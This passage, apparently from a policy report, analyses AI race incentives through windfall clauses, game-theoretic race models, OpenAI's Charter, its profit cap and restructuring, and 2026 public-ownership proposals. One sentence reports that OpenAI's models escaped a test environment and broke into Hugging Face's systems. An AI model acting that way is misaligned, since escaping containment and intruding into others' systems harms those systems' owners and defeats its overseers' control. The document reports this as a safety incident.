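The model may be biased against the clause because it assumes that the loser's payoff shrinks as the winner gives away more, as if that payoff came out of the winner's retained profits. A losing company might instead still have a business of its own, which the clause would not affect. A donation can then narrow the gap between winning and losing even if neither company values it. With enmity at 0.5 and a pledge of 25%, the winner would keep 0.75 and the loser would still have 0.5, so effective enmity would fall to one third. A gift to charity reduces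 racing in Gan's model for this reason, because each company there has an assured value besides the prize.

The hopeful result also depends on safety responding sharply to enmity. In the race model, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety until safety reaches its maximum. People may be much less responsive. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made practically no difference to how often participants chose unsafe development. The experiment changed the risk rather than the prize, however, and they cite earlier contest experiments in which people took greater risks when more of the prize went to the winner. The direction of the effect therefore has some support, but nobody has shown that its size is close to what the formula implies.

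### What later models find

Several later models bear on this result, though none simply repeats it. Gan found that a smaller prize slows companies without making them safe. The same pattern appears in a milder version of the scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe. Removing the contest for the prize lowers that risk to about 10%, while a common rule on pace lowers it to about 4%. In the race model, a full pledge eliminates all risk partly because there is a single winner, whose precautions determine the outcome for everyone.

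The clearest support comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which models two competitors deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. A disaster would hit both competitors whoever deployed first, so each expects the same loss from it whether it deploys or waits. A larger possible disaster therefore does not make either of them wait, but widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Sharing a large enough part of the prize eliminates this region, and Tan names windfall clauses as the means. Making the deployer liable for both sides' losses from the disaster would also eliminate the region.

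In Tan's model, though, the loser gives up far more than profits, because the winner also gains military and geopolitical dominance. A clause that shares profits would leave that dominance in place, and the windfall clause as proposed in 2020 would not even pay the loser. The model therefore supports sharing the prize in general more than it supports a windfall clause.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race at an expected loss only when there are more than a critical number of them. Commitment devices, by which firms bind themselves in advance, can improve the outcome in some of the situations the paper studies. That fits the finding that firms should most want to escape crowded races by agreement, although a clause that every firm must sign is also harder to arrange as the number of firms grows.

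Fudenberg and Koh do not model profit-sharing, but their formulas suggest that a clause taking the same fraction of every profit would not change the behavior of firms that did not value the donations. In their model, a firm's profit grows with its own progress at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's progress at a rate β, and such a clause would change neither rate. Rising brackets would do better because they take a larger share from a firm that has pulled far ahead, which reduces the reward for progress.

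However, making a rival's progress less painful could backfire. In this model, firms jointly hold back only if the danger reaches a certain minimum. In the simplest version, where the danger is constant once firms get ahead of safety research, that minimum is proportional to α − β. If α is 2 and β is 1, cutting β to 0.5 raises the minimum by half. Two firms that race then do each other less damage, so racing together becomes more attractive and it takes more danger to make them stop. In the race model, where firms never consider stopping, making defeat less painful can only help.

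### Chief executives who choose the causes

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and loser value the donations equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Larks, argues that they would value them differently and that the clause could therefore make a race worse.

The argument starts from the fact that a chief executive normally controls little of a company's profit. A founder might own 10% of the shares and a hired manager much less. The rest belongs to outside investors, and the board has a say in what the company does with it. Suppose the company has promised half its profits to good causes that its management chooses. The founder's personal share drops to 5% of profits, but the founder also directs another 50%. The founder can't spend that money on personal luxuries but can spend it on political and social projects,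 which many very rich people care about more, and "the benefit of humanity" is too vague a purpose for a court to police. A founder who values both kinds of spending equally has gone from controlling 10% of the profits to controlling 55%.

The clause also makes losing worse for the heads of competing companies. They probably own shares in the winner through ordinary investment funds, and the clause reduces what those shares pay. The winner instead spends trillions of dollars on causes they may oppose. Many technology executives are politically active and disagree with one another, so they could care more about keeping such a sum from an ideological opponent than about beating a company that pays dividends to millions of investors.

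The race model can represent this by giving the winner and the loser different donation enmities. Suppose the winner values the donations as its own money, so its donation enmity is 0, and the loser likes them no better than the rival's victory, so its donation enmity is *e*. The winner then gets (1 − τ) + τ = 1, and the loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*. These are the same payoffs as without a clause, so a pledge of any size leaves enmity unchanged.

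If the loser dislikes the winner's causes, enmity rises. With *e* at 0.5, half the prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.8 for the loser alone, effective enmity is 0.65. A leader ahead by 0.25 would then cut its safety from 0.5 to about 0.38. In Gan's main scenario, when the prize makes up three quarters of the industry's value instead of half, companies put all the computing power the model allows into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%.

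Readers of the post replied that the original proposal sends the money to a trust outside the company's control, so the chief executive would not be spending it. This answers the strongest version of the argument well. Larks responded that the post was criticizing the clause as companies would probably implement it. No company was known to have set up a binding trust, and management would presumably have a large say in the makeup of any such trust. O'Keefe and colleagues' suggestion that companies get some say in the spending partly supports this worry.

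Another reader asked whether supervision by the company's board would help, but Larks doubted it. A board might stop the money from being spent on yachts, but it would probably defer to management in choosing between respectable causes. Many technology founders also hold shares with extra votes, or have boards full of friends.

A third suggestion was to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would weaken the chief executive's incentive to race, but thought it would leave the clause with little effect. Shareholders who already give to charity could count the company's donations towards what they meant to give anyway, which would put them in much the same position as having no clause.

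The post's own remedy is for every company to name the same recipients in advance. The candidates include everyone in the world (through equal cash payments), the United States government, a class of shareholders without votes, and investors in all the competing companies, though Larks expected this last option to break antitrust law. With common recipients, the donations would be the same whoever won, which is close to what Bova and colleagues assume. But companies would have less reason to sign, because they could no longer use the money to support causes of their choice.

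### The parts of the prize that money cannot divide

Even with a perfectly independent trust, companies may be racing for more than profit. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided freely, and say that it could stand for market share or economic power as well as money. But a company can sign away a percentage of its income much more easily than a percentage of its influence over how people use the most capable AI systems, or of the prestige of having built them first.

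If money makes up only half of what the firms are competing for, pledging all of it amounts to pledging half the prize. In the main case, with *w* at 0.3, this leaves a 14% risk of disaster, where a pledge of the whole prize would leave none. In the late example, the firms could not make the 59% pledge that would bring full safety. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that competitors mind a rival's control over the technology no more than a rival's wealth. None of the models estimates how large the financial part of the prize is.

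For states, money may be an even smaller part of the advantage of winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that advantage depends on how hostile the two states are, how quickly a victory in AI turns into a military lead, and how much the benefits spill over to the loser. A promise of money increases what the loser receives but leaves the other two factors largely unchanged.

A different problem arises when people at a company believe their own laboratory is the safest. Anthropic, for instance, has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Someone who believes this about their own employer has a reason to race other than money. Donations cannot remove that reason, because the person fears that a rival's victory will end in disaster and leave nothing to donate.

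In the race model, such a belief can make a pledge much less effective. If the laggard in the late example thinks the leader's system is 20% less likely to be safe than its own would be with the same precautions, the 59% pledge raises the leader's safety to only about 0.63 instead of 1. If the lead is also 0.1 rather than 0.25, even a pledge of the entire prize leaves the leader's safety at 0.5. To reassure this laggard, the leader would have to offer evidence about its precautions that the laggard could check for itself.

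## OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab that aimed to develop AI for the common good. In 2018 it promised in writing to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building general AI, and a year later it capped its investors' returns. No other frontier developer is known to have made both commitments. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, but the 2018 promise is still on its website.

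### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made the promise in its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI is concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for precautions. It commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The company would work out the details case by case, but it suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

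The Charter obliges a company that has fallen behind to leave the race, while a windfall clause obliges the winner to give away money. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, leaving could make the leader much safer, because the leader skimps on precautions only to keep the next team from overtaking it. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead of OpenAI by 0.1 and of a third company by 0.3. With OpenAI in the race, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13. If OpenAI drops out, the third company becomes the closest rival and the leader's safety rises to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If OpenAI's help then adds 0.2 to the leader's capability, safety reaches about 0.63. If there were no third company, OpenAI's exit would allow the leader to take every precaution.

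The promise works only if the leading project is confident that OpenAI will stop, and the Charter's wording gives it little assurance. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether the other project shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success. Two companies could each expect to succeed first, and then neither would see a reason to step aside. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computing power. Under the suggested trigger, the promise would also take effect only near the end of a race, when OpenAI would have the most to lose by stopping.

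OpenAI promises to help only a safety-conscious project, which gives rivals some reason to be careful. But the project must already be close to AGI, so a company that wants the help also has a reason to hurry.

### How the profit cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up OpenAI LP, a company in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor's returns would stop at an agreed multiple of the sum invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI expected to agree on lower multiples with later investors as it made progress.

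An investor who put $10 million into the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion, an example TechCrunch gave at the time. The investor would have kept all of a $400 million return. A $5 billion return would have been split, with $1 billion going to the investor and $4 billion to the nonprofit.

Above the cap, the nonprofit would receive every dollar, while the top rate in the 2020 windfall clause is 50%. But the clause's brackets are fixed shares of world output, whereas the total OpenAI's investors could receive grew with the amount they invested.

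OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as a safety measure as well as a way of sharing benefits, because shareholders would have less reason to seek unlimited gains by deploying something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". In a hypothetical example, the investor with $10 million chooses between a careful plan with a 90% chance of making the stake worth $1 billion and a hasty plan with a 50% chance of making it worth $5 billion. If the chosen plan fails, the stake is worth nothing. Without a cap, the hasty plan has the higher average payout, at $2.5 billion against $900 million. With the cap, the hasty plan's average payout falls to $500 million, so the careful plan is better for the investor.

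But if both outcomes are ten times smaller, the stake never reaches the cap. The hasty plan pays $250 million on average and the careful one $90 million. The cap therefore encourages caution only in a company that expects to come near it.

The cap offered competitors nothing, because profits above it would go to OpenAI's own nonprofit. Three of the nonprofit's eight directors in March 2019 were OpenAI employees. Larks criticized a similar arrangement in windfall clauses, where a losing company sees its rival's management directing an enormous sum. The nonprofit had a legal duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but people can disagree widely about how to do that.

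The company's structure supported the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. An investor who sued OpenAI over a decision to stop competing would have had a weak case.

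### Later changes to the cap

OpenAI negotiated later caps individually with investors, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the round with the 100-fold cap, as Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI has never published a full list of the caps, so outsiders cannot work out how much it would have had to earn before the nonprofit received anything.

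The cap also became looser. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2023 report in The Economist that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold limit would reach about 207-fold after four years and 619-fold after ten.

The same post argues that a 100-fold limit was always too low. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached the limit by the time the company was worth $300 billion. This somewhat overstates how soon they would reach it, because OpenAI issued new stakes along the way, so each old stake grew in value more slowly than the company did. Still, the limit no longer looked remote, as it had in 2019.

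### Why the need for capital undid the cap

A cap is expensive for investors who are mainly paying for a small chance of an enormous success. Suppose an investor thinks a $1 billion stake in an AI company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $30 billion, a 40% chance of becoming worth $2 billion, and a 50% chance of becoming worthless. Without a cap, the stake is worth $3.8 billion on average. A sixfold cap limits the investor's return to $6 billion and lowers the average to $1.4 billion.

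Selling the investor a larger stake for the same money cannot make up the difference. Even if the stake were large enough for both successful outcomes to reach the $6 billion cap, the average would be only $3 billion, less than the $3.8 billion an uncapped competitor could offer. A company that has signed a windfall clause can compensate new investors with more shares, since the clause takes only a percentage of its profit. A company with a fixed cap can compete for this investor's money only by raising or removing the cap.

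The record fits this explanation. OpenAI said the restructuring would let it raise the capital its mission required. The Japanese investment group SoftBank approved $22.5 billion in funding on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The final agreement with Microsoft also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital (Fortune, 2025). Because the restructuring changed several things at once, SoftBank's condition does not prove that the cap was its main objection. But the finished deal gave every investor conventional shares with no limit on returns.

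*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, by a freelance journalist, similarly argues that the company most feared anything that slowed its fundraising, based on a letter OpenAI's lawyers wrote in May 2025. In that letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, the lawyers replied to nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and accused them of "serious misconceptions" about the company's commitment to its founding principles.

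### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have ended both the profit cap and the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and given the nonprofit shares in return. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the restructuring's critics, used a rumored figure of $30 billion to estimate that the shares would have been between 9% and 19% of the company.

OpenAI needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where the nonprofit operated, because both officials supervise charities. According to Delaware News (2025), Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of others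 besides its shareholders.

The deal closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of additional shares will grow with the price. The foundation's stake implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company, so the foundation would start to receive these shares at a company value of about $5 trillion, or more if the company issues new shares in the meantime.

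The attorneys general won back control for the nonprofit, and its stake was larger than the one rumored under the first plan. The profit cap did not return. It was part of agreements between OpenAI and its investors, and the investors gained from its removal. The public, which might eventually have benefited from the money above the cap, had no contract to enforce. Only the nonprofit's board and the two attorneys general could have insisted on keeping the cap. The attorneys general instead asked whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price for what it gave up.

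### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

Whether the price was fair depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. The table shows how much the nonprofit would receive for different total amounts that OpenAI might distribute. It leaves out the warrant and assumes that the foundation keeps its full 26%.

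| Total value | Nonprofit under the cap | Foundation with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the foundation gets more from shares than it would have under the cap only if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the warrant would add to its stake, but the foundation would need to own 90% of the company to get as much as it would have under the cap.

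If the 20% annual increase applied to every cap, caps totaling $1 trillion would pass $10 trillion within 13 years. Under those caps, the nonprofit would then receive nothing from a company worth $10 trillion, so the shares would be a much better deal. Critics who compare the new structure with a fixed cap may therefore be overstating the loss.

OpenAI emphasizes that the money is available sooner. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives. Taylor also announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. The nonprofit's shares in OpenAI will also gain value as the company grows.

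By the end of 2025 the foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest American charity by assets. The figure comes from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $26.8 billion of the holdings was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held its new shares for only two months.

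Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", while accepting that the foundation can now start spending earlier. The coalition mainly regretted losing the cap because it had limited investors' influence in a future where OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, which is also the future in which a promise to share matters most. The coalition also criticized the pace of giving, since in March 2026 the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its assets, whereas a private foundation would have to pay out 5%. Finally, the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares it proposed in 2026 to give the US government would not come out of the foundation's holding.

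The new structure removes one restraint on risk-taking, because investors again gain from every further increase in the company's value. The foundation's incentives changed less. Under the cap it received money only after an enormous success, so it already had a financial reason to hope for one. It now gains from ordinary growth too, and the warrant rewards it further if the share price rises sharply.

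### The attorneys general's conditions

With the cap gone, most of the remaining restraints on OpenAI are in its agreements with the two states. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and the foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the mission.

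These conditions limit how OpenAI may pursue profit but not how much it may earn. They also depend heavily on a few people. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Court testimony in 2026 partly answers this criticism. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that it lacked detail about when and why the committee had used its powers.

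Almost the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the foundation's board. OpenAI met the deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. When the company's interests conflict with the mission, those nine owe duties to both.

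### Whether the Charter's promise still stands

The agreement with California also requires the company to publish the Charter, which it describes as setting out the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. This gives the promise to stop and assist some official standing, but the agreement does not define what would trigger the promise or what help OpenAI would owe. It also does not list changes to the Charter among the events that require notice to the state. Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so a rival could not sue under it to make OpenAI stop competing.

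In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious competitor. Altman had written that month that AGI is like a "ring of power" that makes people "do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. The Charter would instead have OpenAI respond to the danger of a race by helping one careful project finish first. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work.

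OpenAI has not withdrawn the older promise, however. Not For Private Gain found it unchanged in the online Charter in September 2026, but noted that the company had given little indication of how it regards the commitment.

The question could arise soon. Altman said in 2026 that by the end of the year he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI. If he is right about the speed of progress, any rival roughly level with OpenAI would probably have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could still reply that it expects to build AGI first, or that the rival is not careful enough.

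If the trigger were met and the directors classified stepping aside as a safety issue, they would have to disregard the cost to shareholders. If they classified it as a business decision, they could weigh that cost, which would be enormous. OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". In 2019, by contrast, every investor had agreed in writing that the Charter came first.

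### Musk's lawsuit and the planned stock-market listing

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The dismissal therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it gives little guidance on whether a court would enforce a similar promise in future.

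The restructuring also opened the way to a stock-market listing. In June 2026 OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, announced that it had filed confidentially for one. It was still spending more than it earned, and Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX were preparing their own listings. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*) reported that the listing had been pushed to 2027.

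The foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares, so a listing would not by itself end that control. But it would bring in many shareholders who have never agreed to put the Charter ahead of their investment, and OpenAI would find it harder to explain to them why it was stepping aside for a competitor.

### Whether either promise slowed a rival

No competitor appears to have cited the profit cap or the Charter as a reason to slow down. Some of the people who knew the promises best even started competing companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. They had other reasons too, and the race might have been even faster without the promises. But if the promises had made an OpenAI victory much easier to accept, OpenAI's former staff and backers should have been among the first to be reassured.

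The terms help to explain why they were not, since neither promise rewarded a company that was behind for holding back. Under the cap, a rival that lost to OpenAI would have received only what it gained as a member of the public. The Charter offered something only to a rival that was winning, and only if OpenAI approved of that rival.

OpenAI held back some of its own work in 2026 for reasons that did not depend on whether a competitor was ahead. In July it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. It later slowed some training while it prepared new safeguards for its next model, Astra, whose hacking abilities were approaching the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety rules. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

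A rival could rely more on the Charter's promise if OpenAI specified what help it would give and named an independent party to decide when the promise applies. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked the company to say in its first annual mission report whether it remains committed to the promise and what it has done to prepare to keep it.

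## Offers of company shares to the public in 2026

In April 2026, about six months after removing its profit cap, OpenAI proposed another way of sharing its gains, through a public wealth fund. The publicly owned fund would hold shares donated by AI companies and pass the returns on to citizens. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill that would take half of every large American AI company, and President Donald Trump spoke warmly of smaller public stakes.

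These plans offer ownership now, while a windfall clause promises a share of profits later. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but none of the plans would reward a company for holding back.

### OpenAI's 5% and President Trump's interest

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government about 5% of the company. The Next Web (2026) calculated that the shares would be worth roughly $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 for each person in the United States.

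OpenAI wanted other leading developers to give similar stakes. Altman had raised the idea with Trump and with the commerce and treasury secretaries, and had spoken to Sanders. But Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the idea as very preliminary. How the gains would be passed on to the public was undecided, though one possibility was to put the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts the government had created for children.

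Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. He thought a public share in their success would be "a beautiful thing", and people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His administration had already taken stakes in the technology companies Intel and IBM. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reported that Vice President JD Vance later said Trump supported a public stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the gains arrive, so that they share in the growth.

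If OpenAI gave the government shares, the gift would be harder to undo than a windfall clause, because the government would own them from the first day. Until then, OpenAI owes the public nothing under this plan. In September, the coalition Not For Private Gain still described the shares as a proposal by OpenAI. An October blog post by Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also treated a government fund as an idea under discussion.

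### Senator Sanders's 50%

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would own about $7 trillion of stock at the valuations of the time, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

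According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and smaller companies would owe it once they reached the threshold. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public received half of only the AI business. A company could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same.

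Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One would be an expert in AI safety. The commission would vote the fund's shares, and Sanders says it would use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. This would start at $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person, but Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* that some of the money would go to programs such as health care, education and housing. Fast-growing technology companies often pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold shares to cover every payout, a 50% holding would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the public's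 voting power would shrink with it.

The bill would become binding only if both houses of Congress passed it and, normally, the president signed it. The president's administration has discussed far smaller stakes. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called the bill a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). If the bill has not passed when the Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

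### What Anthropic and its founders have said

*Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes Anthropic as "sitting it out" when Trump raised the idea in June. Anthropic does not reject public ownership in principle. Its policy work mentions national wealth funds with stakes in AI, as Sanders's bill summary emphasizes, and the company has argued for investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

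Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more weight on taxes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If AI permanently reduces the demand for human work, he suggests funding long-term income support with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. He mentions investment accounts as another option but does not offer any of Anthropic's shares. Separately, he wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four kinds of serious danger, and the government to be able to block models that fail. Such a rule would restrain every developer it covered, regardless of who owned it.

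All of Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026. This is a larger fraction than Sanders's bill would take, but of a much smaller sum. If the founders together owned 10% of the company, their pledge would cover 8% of its value, and investors would give up nothing. The essay did not name recipients who could demand the money, so the public has to rely on the founders' word.

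The pledge probably does little to slow a race. A founder with shares worth $20 billion would keep $4 billion, which lowers the personal reward for winning. But a founder who cares about the causes still has $16 billion to give away, and would have more if the company did better. The heads of competing companies get nothing from the pledge unless they like the same causes. The pledge may still affect how the founders run the company, since people who plan to keep little of their wealth have less to lose personally by slowing down.

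### How a levy of 5% or 50% would affect a race

A levy that takes the same percentage of every company reduces the value of losing as well as the value of winning. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the ratio between the two matters, so the levy doesn't change the companies' behavior, whether it is 5% or 50%. In Gan's model, too, the levy would take equal fractions of the prize and of the value each company is sure to keep, so the prize would still make up half of the industry's value.

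The same is true in the earlier invented example, in which two companies compete for a prize of 100. With no promise or levy, racing adds 14 to a company's average winnings whatever its rival does, and raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points.

Racing adds 13.3 to what a company keeps under a 5% levy, and 7 under a 50% levy. A company that cares only about its winnings therefore still races under the 50% levy. By racing, it keeps 32 instead of 25 if its rival is careful, and 15 instead of 8 if its rival races.

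A large levy can discourage racing if a disaster would also cause the owners losses that the levy doesn't affect, such as the loss of their other investments or their lives. Suppose they value this outside loss at 50. Racing raises the chance of it by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 10. They still race under a 5% levy, where they gain 13.3 from racing, but hold back under a 50% levy, where they gain only 7. The table shows how large the outside loss must be under each arrangement before racing is no longer worthwhile. In the last row there is no levy, and the winner pays 5 to a loser that was careful.

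| Arrangement | Average gain from racing | Outside loss that makes racing unattractive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No levy | 14 | More than 70 |
| 5% levy on every company | 13.3 | More than 66.5 |
| 50% levy on every company | 7 | More than 35 |
| Winner pays 5 to a careful loser | 10.8 | More than 54 |

The payment to a careful loser reduces the gain from racing by 3.2, while the 5% levy reduces it by 0.7. A payment of about 11 would reduce it as much as the 50% levy. The levy is inefficient for this purpose because it takes money from both careful and careless companies, and none of it goes to a competitor that held back.

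Lawmakers could change that by exempting careful companies. In the example, a 50% levy on racing companies alone would make caution the better choice even for owners who cared only about money. Caution would yield 50, against 32 for racing, if the rival was careful, and 16, against 15, if the rival raced. If every company then chose caution, the fund would collect nothing. Officials would also need a reliable way to tell which companies had been careful. Sanders's bill has no such exemption.

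The levy's effect on investment is harder to predict. Sanders's tax applies once, so people who trusted Congress not to repeat it could buy new shares in a company that had already paid without expecting to lose any of them. Investors in start-ups would have more reason to worry, because someone who bought 20% of a young company would own 10% after it reached $200 million in yearly AI revenue. That could make it harder for new competitors to enter, and in the race model, having fewer competitors reduces the danger.

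The revenue threshold also means that a laboratory that trained very powerful models but sold little would owe no tax. The tax would therefore give laboratories a reason to delay selling their models, but not to delay building them.

### Half the votes in every company

Sanders's bill could affect the race more through votes than through money. He says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and a commission with half the votes in every leading American company could press them all to slow down together, so that none had to fear its American rivals would use the slowdown to get ahead. In Gan's main scenario, a common pace reduces the risk of catastrophe more than ending the contest for the prize does. A 5% holding would give the government very little power to set such a pace.

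Half the votes would not put the commission in charge of research, however. Shareholders usually elect directors and approve mergers but leave decisions about training and releasing models to managers. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block many proposals but could not pass its own without support from other shareholders. It would also have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and these goals could conflict when a pause threatened a company's finances.

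The commission would also have no votes in Chinese developers. Critics quoted by The Center Square said the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The rules against moving headquarters partly address the concern about work moving abroad, but they do not stop investors and researchers from starting new companies elsewhere. The tax itself takes shares rather than cash, so it would not reduce a company's computing equipment or bank balance. The disadvantage to American companies would come mainly from weaker incentives for staff who own shares, investors' fear of another levy, and any slowdown that the commission imposed.

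### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when those companies grow, so it may hesitate to regulate them. The conflict gets worse as the stake gets bigger. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payout would fall by about $100. A fund with 5% of the same companies would lose $70 billion, and each payout would fall by about $10. Large payments would give voters a direct interest in the companies' success, and politicians would struggle to defend a pause that reduced those payments.

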